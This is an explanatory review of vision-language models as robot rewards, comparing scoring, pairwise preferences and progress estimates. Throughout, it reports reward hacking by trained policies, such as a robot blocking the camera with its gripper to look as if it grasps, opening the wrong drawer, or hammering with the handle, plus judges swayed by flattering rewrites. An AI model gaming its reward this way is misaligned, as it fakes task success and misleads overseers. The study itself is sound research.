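# Vision-language model comparisons and progress estimates as robot rewards

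## Rewards from images and the judgements a model can give

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to increase that reward. In much recent work, the reward comes from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text, scores or probabilities. Given camera images and a sentence describing the task, a VLM can score each image, pick the better of two images or attempts, or estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Researchers first used scores, then comparisons and progress estimates. One argument for the later methods is that a robot trained on them should be less able to get high rewards without doing the task.

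### One robot, three drawers

Take a robot arm in front of a chest with three drawers. Its instruction is "open the middle drawer". The state is the full condition of the scene at one moment, including the pose of the arm and how far each drawer stands open. The robot usually has only an observation of that state, such as a camera image. Its policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into actions, and one attempt at the task with that policy is a rollout. After every action the robot receives a reward r. Training pushes the policy towards a high discounted return, the sum

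G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

A rollout of the drawer task can end in several ways, and four of them are enough to tell most rewards apart:

- Success: the middle drawer stands open at the end.
- No movement: the arm moves about or stops, and every drawer stays where it was.
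- Opened, then pushed shut: the robot opens the middle drawer and closes it again. This is a setback, a loss of progress already made.
- Wrong drawer: the robot opens the upper drawer. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this task in *CriticHack* to study wrong-object failures. They counted a rollout as a success if the middle drawer opened by at least 54 mm.

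### What a hand-written reward costs

The obvious reward for the drawer task is 1 when the middle drawer is open and 0 otherwise. This reward is accurate but hard to learn from, because an untrained policy almost never opens the drawer. Nearly every rollout gets 0, so the algorithm can't distinguish the failures that came close from the rest. Engineers therefore add terms for partial achievement, such as a small reward for moving the gripper towards the handle, and adjust the weights until training works.

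That adjustment is mostly guesswork. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, where the agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Even for this task, 53% of them wrote a reward under which the best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. This was partly because experts treated the reward as a grade for each action in its situation, while the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole rollout. In this grid world, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the agent learns to walk to the water and keep drinking.

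The program also has to measure whatever it rewards. In a simulator it can read the drawer's position from memory, but it can't do that with a real kitchen drawer. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the equipment earlier projects had installed to take such measurements: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. Each new task needed its own equipment. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) points out that soft objects are more difficult, because measuring the full state of a rope or a cloth requires instruments on every part of it, and attaching sensors to food is harder still. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes many of the available workarounds as "manual and tedious".

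Factories have better instruments, but many of them make small batches of many products. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, describe manual programming for this kind of assembly as brittle and costly to adapt. A written reward for even one assembly task can have many parts. The one in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) includes a reward for success, a penalty for collisions, exceeding the motion limits or running out of steps, and another penalty of 0.01 per step. Two other functions reward the separate agents that control position and orientation. A robot meant for hundreds of tasks would need hundreds of such designs. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, give this as the reason for moving to a single evaluator that takes the task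 description as an input.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

The VLM rewards of 2023 mostly relied on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI researchers had published in 2021. One network turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector), the other does the same for an image, and training on captioned pictures brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used that closeness directly as the reward. With L for the vector of the task sentence and I(s) for the vector of the image of state s,

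R(s) = L · I(s) / (‖L‖ ‖I(s)‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This is an absolute score, a number given to one state on its own, without a second item to compare it with. It needs no human labels and no further training of CLIP.

With prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a success rate of 100%. A rollout counted as a success if a human rater saw the pose for at least half of it. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, while "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" stayed at 0%. The results depended heavily on how the scene looked. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of rollouts with the simulator's standard textures, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% after the researchers also moved the camera. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*,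 Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind likewise found that larger models of this family gave more accurate rewards.

Later VLMs answer questions in words, so researchers can ask them for a score directly. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this as a baseline for their own comparison-based method. They showed the VLM an image and the goal, asked for a score from 0 to 1, and trained a reward model on the answers. (A reward model is a learned function that turns observations and a task description into the reward.) On a simulated drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout a demonstration that fully opened the drawer. This was probably because the VLM had given most of the training images a 0, so a model that always predicts 0 makes little error. In the same experiments, CLIP similarity solved only the easiest of the seven tasks, balancing a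 pole on a cart.

Papers tend to call such scores "noisy", a word that covers several faults. A score can be too coarse, like the row of zeros. It can respond to textures and camera angles that are irrelevant to the task. It can also be wrong in a consistent direction, the fault that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They took recorded behaviour that matched its instruction and broke the match by playing the recording backwards, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting one off. The similarity scores stayed high. They argue that cosine similarity reflects shared words but misses how a changed word alters the meaning, so "take the red pill" lies close to "take the blue pill". By the same reasoning, a chest with its upper drawer open should score well for "open the middle drawer".

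Their agents trained on VLM rewards often did worse than those rewarded only for exploring. When the researchers deliberately corrupted a perfect reward, false positives (reward for behaviour that fails the instruction) lowered the final score more than false negatives did. The agents played games and navigated grid worlds, so the numbers do not apply to robot arms, but the direction of these effects probably does.

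Newer models still have this problem. In *VLAW* (2026), a current open VLM answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded, yes or no. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives, though this was checked on only 40 hand-labelled rollouts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that scores taken straight from a pretrained model often need rescaling, a threshold or differencing before they can serve as rewards.

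### Exploitation, random error and slow learning

A policy exploits its learned reward when it raises that reward through behaviour that does not achieve the intended task. Exploitation predates VLM rewards. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that had to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people judged a robot's grasping from video, and the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

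Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of reward hacking. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. Across all stochastic policies, though not for some finite sets of policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. Nearly any learned reward therefore leaves some room for exploitation, and experiments can measure how much of it training uses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a sensible restriction that the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with. This excludes bad rewards such as the true reward multiplied by −1, even though training on them also ends badly.

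The definition at the head of this passage is looser than the formal one because it does not require task success to fall. Luo and colleagues, for example, observed a policy that learned to open the middle drawer more often and the upper drawer more often too.

If a reward model's errors were random, independent from step to step and equally large for every outcome, they would average out over thousands of rollouts. Training would take longer, but the better outcome would still receive more reward. A policy can exploit an error only if the error favours behaviour the policy can repeat. A reward model that stays fixed during training makes many such errors, since it gives the same image the same wrong score every time. Errors that look scattered across a test set become a reliable source of reward once the policy finds them. Singh and colleagues describe this problem for image classifiers,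 where the policy reaches states unlike any in the training data and the classifier wrongly classifies them as successes. They had a person check the states that the classifier rated most likely to be successes, because only those can be false positives.

Slow learning is different again. A reward that stays at zero gives the policy nothing to learn from, and nothing to exploit either.

A success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose a trained policy opens the middle drawer in 30% of rollouts. In the other 70%, the arm may never have touched a handle, or it may have opened the upper drawer and received nearly full reward. Determining which happened requires both the learned reward and an independent record of outcomes, from before and after training. Many papers report only the success rate, which Liang and colleagues observe reflects the evaluator, the learning algorithm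 and the control system together.

For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the humanoid policy with the highest CLIP reward, and for "arms crossed" that policy never succeeded. They suspect that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. If so, the humanoid may have exploited the reward by standing still for a good score, but the 0% success rate alone cannot confirm this. Their post, *VLM-RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, mentions behaviour that looked like reward hacking with smaller CLIP models and disappeared with larger ones. It names robustness to optimisation pressure as the first major open question.

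### The question, the function and the payment

Labels such as "preference reward" and "progress reward" conflate three choices: what to ask the VLM, what function to learn from its answers, and what quantity to give the policy as reward. A designer can combine these choices fairly freely. Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish what an evaluator estimates, the form of its output, and how that output is used.

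| Method | Question put to the VLM | Function learned from the answers | Quantity paid at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | How well does this image match the sentence? | None | The similarity |
| Score from 0 to 1 | How well does this image achieve the goal? | Predicted score of an image | The predicted score |
| RL-VLM-F | Which of two images better achieves the goal? | Utility of an image | The utility |
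| Progress, reward for level | How much of the task is complete? | None, or a trained progress estimator | The current estimate |
| Progress, reward for change | How much of the task is complete? | None, or a trained progress estimator | The current estimate minus the previous one |

RL-VLM-F uses comparisons to fit a utility, a per-item number that is higher for preferred items. The policy's reward is the utility of its current image alone, so the reward resembles the 0-to-1 score even though it was learned from comparisons. The two progress methods use the same question and can use the same estimator, and they differ only in how they turn the estimate into a reward. A progress estimate is absolute in form, since it rates one moment of a rollout on a fixed scale, but the reward can be the change in that estimate.

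Choosing what to ask a VLM is separate from choosing how to turn its answers into reward, and different arguments apply to each. The claim that a VLM compares images more reliably than it scores them is relevant to what to ask, while the worry that a policy will stall in a highly scored state, because staying there earns more reward than finishing, is relevant to how to assign reward.

When the robot opens the middle drawer and pushes it shut, the last image looks the same as if nothing had moved, so no question about that image alone can reveal the setback. Suppose a VLM estimates progress at five moments of that rollout as 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Without discounting, reward for level adds up to 2 and reward for change adds up to 0. A rollout without any movement gets 0 either way, so only reward for level gives opening and shutting the drawer a higher total than doing nothing. If the robot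 instead opens the upper drawer and the VLM mistakes it for the middle one, the estimates rise from 0 to 1 as they would for a success, and both methods give the mistake full reward.

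## Asking which of two images or trajectories is better

A VLM that scores almost every image 0 may still recognise which of two images shows a drawer further open. Preference comparisons rely on this by having the VLM judge which of two images, segments (short stretches of a rollout) or trajectories better achieves the stated goal. Roboticists had already trained robots on comparisons made by people, who often find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to grade one. In RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues replaced the people with a VLM. Later methods keep much of their procedure.

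### The RL-VLM-F training loop

The robot first explores without any task reward. This warm-up comes from *PEBBLE* (2021), an algorithm for learning from human comparisons, and it gives the robot varied experience so that the first comparisons carry some information. RL-VLM-F then repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program stores every camera image along with the states, actions and rewards.
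2. After a fixed number of steps (4,000 in the drawer task), the program draws pairs of stored images at random, 40 pairs at a time. The two images in a pair can come from different rollouts.
3. In the analysis prompt, the VLM receives both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. It answers in free text.
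4. The labelling prompt repeats the questions and the VLM's answers, and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the text is unsure or there is no difference.
5. The program discards the pairs labelled −1 and adds the others to a growing set of labelled pairs.
6. It trains the reward model on that set.
7. It recomputes the reward of every stored step with the updated reward model, and policy training continues on the relabelled experience.

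The relabelling matters because the learning algorithm reuses old experience. Without relabelling, steps stored early in training would keep the rewards assigned by a reward model trained on hardly any comparisons.

Only the goal description, for example "to open the drawer", changes between tasks. The analysis prompt also seems to have been worth including at the time. When Wang and colleagues asked for the label directly, in one prompt, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

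The policy's input is the positions of the gripper and the objects, taken from the simulator. Only the VLM and the reward model use images.

### From answers to utilities

A label says something about two images, but the policy needs a number at every step. RL-VLM-F gets one from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives every image s a utility r(s) and assumes that the probability of preferring image s₁ to image s₀ is

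P(s₁ ≻ s₀) = exp r(s₁) / (exp r(s₀) + exp r(s₁)).

If s₁ has a utility of 2.0 and s₀ a utility of 1.0, the probability that s₁ is preferred is 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so utilities of 5.0 and 4.0 also give 0.73, and equal utilities give 0.5. For segments longer than one image, the model adds up the utilities of all the states in each segment and compares the sums.

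The reward model is a neural network that computes r(s) from an image. With y = 1 when the VLM preferred s₁ and y = 0 when it preferred s₀, training minimises the average over all labelled pairs of

loss = −[ y log P(s₁ ≻ s₀) + (1 − y) log P(s₀ ≻ s₁) ].

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the VLM chose the image with the higher utility and 1.31 if it chose the other one. Training therefore changes utilities most where the network's ranking differs from the VLM's.

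The gap between two images' utilities reflects how consistently the VLM prefers one to the other, which is only loosely related to how much closer to the goal that image is. If the VLM prefers one kind of image to another in 73% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0. If it prefers that kind every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether the drawer is open 1 cm further or 10 cm further. RL-VLM-F limits this effect because the last layer of its network keeps utilities between −1 and 1. The gap therefore can't exceed 2, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 0.88.

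Although the VLM makes comparisons, the policy still receives a reward r(s) based on its current image alone. A half-open drawer earns the same reward whether the robot is opening it or pushing it shut. Comparisons may well make the reward values more accurate, but those values still rate the current state rather than the change from the previous one.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) collects the same kind of image-pair labels but uses the learned utility only to supplement a true reward for success. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines absolute and relative rewards.

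### What the 2024 experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, training each policy five times from different random seeds. One task was the pole on a cart. Three came from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles objects on a table: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three involved deformable materials: folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. They used Google's Gemini-Pro to provide the labels for every task except cloth folding, where it performed poorly and they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead.

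The most informative baseline was "VLM Score", which used the 0-to-1 scores. It had the same VLM, network design and number of queries as RL-VLM-F, and differed mainly in the question put to the VLM and the loss used to fit the answers. RL-VLM-F did better on all seven tasks. Comparisons are less vulnerable to the collapse to zero that spoiled the baseline's reward on the drawer task, because RL-VLM-F discards a pair when the VLM rates both images equally bad, whereas the baseline keeps two more zeros as training data.

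The researchers also trained policies on labels derived from the benchmarks' hand-written rewards. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these policies on every task except folding the cloth. It beat them on sweeping the cube, probably because the hand-written reward included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

To measure label accuracy, they sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true progress between the two images. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels rose, and wrong labels and "no difference" answers became less common. The trend was clearest in the pole, drawer and ball tasks. In every task, the VLM gave more correct labels than wrong ones.

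The low accuracy on similar images is a problem near the end of a task, where "almost done" and "done" can look much alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a similar pair, in which the poles lean at almost the same angle but in opposite directions. In another of its examples, the ball was already in the goal, but the VLM described it as out of view and preferred the other image. Similarity didn't cause that error, and the VLM could repeat it whenever the ball is in the same place. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), whose own method asks for absolute ratings, found that a loss designed for wrong labels improved RL-VLM-F only slightly, and suggests that ambiguous pairs limit its performance more than wrong labels do.

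The setting was also easier than a real robot setup. In the MetaWorld tasks, the researchers made the robot transparent in the images, pointed the camera at the object and started the gripper close to it. They suggest that software could remove the robot from real camera images. Hiding the arm makes the drawer easier for the VLM to assess, but it also removes a known way to exploit the reward. In OpenAI's experiment, the gripper appeared to grasp an object by moving in front of it, which a transparent gripper can't do. Several later studies hid the robot in the same way, so their results have the same limitation.

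### Short videos instead of single images

An image of a half-open drawer does not show which way the drawer is moving. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, gave the VLM three frames from each segment: the first, the middle and the last. Their method, PLARE, then leaves out the reward model altogether. It keeps the form of the Bradley–Terry model but replaces a segment's total utility with

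Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the robot took at step t, and α is a constant. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the other one. The VLM still answers a relative question, but there is no learned reward and no payment to the policy.

PLARE learns from recordings. For four MetaWorld tasks, the researchers used a dataset of 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful, and asked for 10,000 comparisons. The average success rates were:

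| Method | Average success on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 51.9% |
| RL-VLM-F, adapted to recorded data | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| The PLARE objective with true labels | 78.3% |

PLARE and the adapted RL-VLM-F used the same labels, so the 8-point gap reflects dropping the reward model and is not evidence on whether three frames are better than one. Some of the gap may also come from tuning, because Luu and colleagues chose the best regularisation setting for each task but say that RL-VLM-F's reward model would have needed additional tuning to work well on recordings.

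Between 69% and 81% of the VLM's labels were correct, depending on the task. Leaving out the pairs that the VLM labeled equal improved success on all four tasks, which supports RL-VLM-F's practice of discarding them. The researchers also ran ten trials per method on each of two real-world tasks, lifting a banana and opening a drawer. PLARE succeeded most often, and the policy trained on CLIP similarity failed completely.

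PLARE's policy learns from recordings and never acts during training, so it cannot search for states that the VLM misjudges. The results therefore don't show how reliable the VLM's comparisons remain when a policy learns by trial and error.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) returns to learning by trial and error and adds a second source of reward. A language model writes several candidate reward functions as code, and the method keeps the one that agrees best with the VLM's preferences between short videos. The same preferences are used to train a reward model on images. The policy's reward is the sum of the coded reward and the learned one.

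CoRe combines comparisons with progress ratings. The VLM sees images of the start and of the completed task, and is prompted to rate the progress of every frame from 0 to 1 before it chooses a video. An extra term in the training loss pushes the utilities of the frames towards the same pattern as these ratings. The VLM is also prompted to prefer the video whose final frame is closer to completion. Under that rule, if the task is to open a drawer, a video in which the robot opens it and shuts it again within the segment has no advantage over one in which nothing moves.

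On seven MetaWorld tasks, CoRe averaged 99.0% success, against 56.8% for RL-VLM-F and 99.3% for the benchmark's hand-written reward. It used 500 labels per task where RL-VLM-F used 5,000. The improvement looks like strong evidence for video comparisons until one averages the results for CoRe's separate parts:

| Reward for the policy | Average success on seven MetaWorld tasks |
|---|---|
| Video preferences, without the progress ratings | 42.3% |
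| RL-VLM-F | 56.8% |
| Video preferences with the progress ratings | 59.0% |
| Coded reward, chosen by its agreement with preferences | 83.4% |
| CoRe (coded and learned reward together) | 99.0% |

Using a tenth of the labels, the learned reward alone did about as well as RL-VLM-F, but it needed the progress ratings to do so. Most of the remaining gain came with the code, which uses object positions directly instead of judging images. On the three tasks with cloth, rope and water, where positions are harder to put into a formula, the learned reward did better than the code.

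Ni and colleagues also checked the labels and found that the VLM preferred the correct video in 51.5% of pairs, preferred the wrong one in 15.0% and had no preference in the rest. With single images, it preferred the correct one in 41.6% of pairs and the wrong one in 15.6%. Videos yielded more usable labels, but the share of pairs labeled wrongly hardly changed. Among pairs with a definite answer, accuracy was about 73% for images and 77% for videos.

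Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3 Flash raised the learned reward's success rate on a hammer-and-nail task from 49.3% to 62.6%, still far below the rate for the combination with code. The researchers then ran each simulation-trained policy on a real arm twenty times per task. CoRe's policy drove in the nail in 80% of attempts and RL-VLM-F's in 35%. *Robometer* (2026) uses trajectory comparisons to train a general reward model.

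### Saving the expensive labels

Large VLMs are slow labellers. At about five seconds per query, 20,000 queries take more than a day. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) used a small CLIP-type model for most of the labelling and asked people about the uncertain pairs.

PrefVLM uses a small model to compute the similarity between the task sentence and each frame of a 50-step segment, then adds up the results. It scores two segments separately this way, and the one with the higher total becomes the preferred segment. RL-VLM-F does the reverse, starting with a comparison of two images and ending up with a number for each.

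Because such labels are often wrong, PrefVLM checks each one against the current reward model. It keeps labels to which the reward model assigns a high probability and flips those with an extremely low probability. People then label a random sample of the remaining pairs. PrefVLM uses their answers to train the reward model and adjust two small layers on top of the similarity model. It also trains these layers to predict the robot's action from two successive images, which helps them adapt as the robot's behaviour changes.

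On five MetaWorld tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. The similarity model's labels did not work without human help, even after the sorting. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on bad labels is bad at choosing which labels to keep, so the sorting amplified the errors.

The same group extended the method in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). The extension, ROVED, allows the expensive labeller to be either a person or a large VLM. Across eight MetaWorld tasks, ROVED needed 50% to 80% fewer expensive labels than PEBBLE to reach similar success. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the expensive labeller, it did at least as well as RL-VLM-F with half as many Gemini labels, though the researchers could afford to test only a few tasks with Gemini. A similarity model adjusted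 on one task, such as closing a window, was also a useful starting point for related tasks, such as opening it.

ROVED flips a label when the reward model gives it a probability below 1 in 1,000. This is a sensible way to correct random errors, but it protects less against errors that the similarity model makes consistently, because the reward model will have learned the same errors and will give the wrong labels a high probability. Only the expensive labels can correct these errors, and ROVED requests those labels only for pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain.

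### Ranking several images at once

People find it tiring to rank five similar pictures, but a VLM can do it in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested whether such rankings train better rewards than pairs do. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best image of all, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For K images ranked from s₁ (best) to s_K (worst), the probability of the ranking is

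P(s₁ ≻ s₂ ≻ … ≻ s_K) = ∏ₖ exp r(sₖ) / (exp r(sₖ) + exp r(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp r(s_K)).

If three images have utilities of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the best image ranks first with probability 0.67 and the second ranks above the third with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. For two images, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. As before, the learned function gives each image a utility, and the policy receives that utility as its reward at every step.

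The experiments covered three MetaWorld tasks with five seeds each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images at a time. A control method used the same kind of rankings but split each one into all the pairs it implies and fitted those with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the average final success rates. For the two ranking methods, it shows the best of the three ranking lengths, which slightly overstates their performance.

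| Feedback | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F (pairs, two prompts) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one prompt | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 89% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings with Plackett–Luce | 86% | 54% | 41% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the door task, RL-VLM-F's five runs ended between 0% and 95%. Only one of Katkuri and colleagues' nine matched comparisons between Plackett–Luce and the split rankings had a p-value below 0.05, and it rose to 0.405 after they corrected for the number of tests. The results best support the conclusion that rankings work about as well as pairs. Rankings took half as many queries, with four rankings per round using 728 calls over a whole run, while RL-VLM-F's two prompts for each of four pairs used 1,456. The second prompt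 brought no clear benefit here, unlike in 2024, perhaps because the newer VLM needs a separate analysis less.

The choice of images given to the VLM may matter more than the formula. In a small test on the drawer, with one ranking of three images per round, Katkuri and colleagues replaced random images with images from different stages of the task, and average success rose from 27% to 93%. These figures come from only three seeds, but they fit the earlier finding that VLMs label dissimilar images more accurately.

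The researchers reported that they tried several camera positions before they found tasks that worked with the VLMs, and that scenes with grasping were particularly difficult. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in their preliminary tests, although Ni and colleagues got 84% and 89% on two tasks with the same model in CoRe, which also used a coded reward.

### Success rates and exploitation

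These studies measure task success or, for cloth, rope and water, the return under the benchmark's own reward. None of them separates exploitation of the reward model from other causes of failure. In the CoRe experiments, for example, the policy trained with RL-VLM-F never pressed the button, either because it exploited the reward model or because the reward was too erratic to follow.

Wang et al. and Ni et al. compared learned rewards with true progress, but mainly along expert demonstrations. RL-VLM-F's reward was noisy there, though it usually peaked near the end of the task. Demonstrations are a poor test for reward exploitation, because an expert has no reason to visit the strange states where a reward model goes wrong. Ni et al. also mapped the learned reward over different positions of an object, which covers more of those states but doesn't show whether a policy would seek them out.

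RL-VLM-F partly protects against errors in its reward model. If the policy finds an image that the reward model overrates, that image enters the pool for new comparisons, where the VLM can correct the error. But if the VLM also misjudges the image, further comparisons reinforce the error. This protection depends little on using comparisons, since the VLM Score baseline collected new scores on the same schedule.

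The most suggestive result comes from the ROVED experiments, where success rose and then fell when Ghosh and colleagues left the similarity model unadjusted. They attribute the fall to the reward becoming more misaligned during training. A policy that exploited the learned reward would produce the same curve, but the learned reward should then keep rising, and they did not plot it.

Ni and colleagues describe reward hacking in the hammer task, where a policy rewarded only for success learned to strike the nail with the handle. They argue that choosing coded rewards by preference avoids such behaviour, but they do not report how often CoRe's policies used the handle. If the benchmark counts a nail driven in with the handle as a success, readers can't infer this from CoRe's 98% success rate on the task either.

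The tasks also limit what could go wrong. MetaWorld's drawer task has only one drawer, so a policy cannot open the wrong one and be rewarded for it.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) plotted a VLM's reward next to the true reward throughout training. In its example, the VLM judged from the images so far whether the robot had completed a task, and its answer set the policy's reward to 0 or 1. The VLM's reward rose even though the policy never achieved the task, because the VLM kept reporting successes that had not happened. The VLM was making absolute judgements rather than comparisons, and none of the comparison studies above includes an equivalent plot for its own reward.

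## Whether comparing cancels the judge's errors

RL-VLM-F learned more from comparisons than from scores given by the same VLM. One explanation is specific to that experiment, in which the VLM scored most of the drawer images 0. Another is more general and, if correct, would make comparison rewards safer as well as more accurate:

1. A VLM's scores contain errors that affect both images in a pair equally, such as those from lighting, the camera angle or a habit of scoring low.
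2. These errors cancel when the VLM compares the two images.
3. An ordering of the images is enough to train a policy.
4. Rewards learned from comparisons are therefore harder to exploit than rewards learned from scores.

### Errors that both images share

Some of a judge's errors are shared by the items it compares. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), an AI judge graded other models' answers about 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on average than three human annotators did, yet it ranked the models in almost the same order. According to *VLM-AR3L*, a learned absolute reward can shift for old states whenever the reward model trains on new ones, while relative rewards stay stable.

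To see what cancels, write the VLM's score for an image x as

s(x) = q(x) + b + e(x),

where q(x) is the true progress, b is the shared error and e(x) is the error specific to that image. The difference between two scores is

s(x₁) − s(x₀) = q(x₁) − q(x₀) + e(x₁) − e(x₀),

and b has disappeared. Suppose the middle drawer is 40% open in one image and 70% open in the other, and the VLM scores everything 0.3 too low. It gives 0.1 and 0.4, and the difference of 0.3 is exactly right.

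Errors specific to each image do not cancel. If they are independent with variance σ², the difference between the two scores has error variance 2σ². If the total errors in the two scores each have variance σ² and have correlation ρ, the error variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than that of a single score only when ρ is above 0.5. Two frames of the same video probably meet that condition, but two real-world images taken in different light may not.

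A VLM given both images at once may do better than this subtraction. If the drawer is 10% open in one image and 25% open in the other, the low-scoring VLM would give each image 0, the lowest score, but it might still pick the image with the drawer further open if it were given both together.

*Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on training language models, estimated the benefit of comparing texts rather than scoring them. When two texts were one point apart in quality, the judge chose the better one in 55.1% of 864 comparisons. The estimated noise was 4.5 times lower than with absolute scores, which had compressed differences in quality by 97%. Under the same statistical model, 4.5 times as much noise would lower accuracy on such pairs only from 55% to about 51%, and both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

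The larger problem is the step from cancellation to exploitation. An error shared by every behaviour favours none of them, so a policy can't exploit it. If every image scores 0.3 too low, each 100-step rollout loses 30 points of undiscounted return and the best policy stays the same. Lighting that changes between rollouts makes returns noisier, but a robot arm usually can't choose the lighting. Removing shared errors can therefore make learning faster, but it removes little that a policy could have exploited. (Episodes that end early are an exception, discussed below.)

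### Errors that depend on what the image shows

Now suppose the same VLM detects how far a drawer is open but not which drawer it is. The instruction is still to open the middle one.

| Images compared | True progress | VLM scores | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer 40% open; middle drawer 70% open | 0.4; 0.7 | 0.1; 0.4 | Second (correct) |
| Middle drawer 40% open; upper drawer 70% open | 0.4; 0 | 0.1; 0.4 | Second (wrong) |

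The scores in the two rows are identical, so no arithmetic on them can reveal the mistake. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences will give the open upper drawer a high utility. Seeing the two images together might help the VLM distinguish the drawers, but that improvement in perception would have to be tested separately for each VLM and task.

Visual judges do carry such errors into comparisons. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) found that misleading visual changes made judges favour the altered images in pairwise tests, even after averaging over both image orders. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a related bias in which judges comparing two answers about an image tend to favour the more informative answer and give less weight to whether it matches the image. Swapping the order of the answers does not fix this bias either.

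### Judging in pairs and judging alone

The most detailed controlled evidence concerns text. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open language models as judges of answers, both in pairs and individually on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers took the answer a judge had ranked lower, rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts, and repeated the judging. The judge's preference reversed in about 35% of cases with pairwise judging and 9% with individual scoring. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant to these changes.

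Coarse scores may explain part of this difference. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, scoring produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge that gives most answers the same score will seldom change its verdict. But coarseness doesn't explain all of it. Tripathi and colleagues also paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with an assertive one that broke some of them. Scoring picked the better answer about as often as it did without the assertive tone, whereas pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions.

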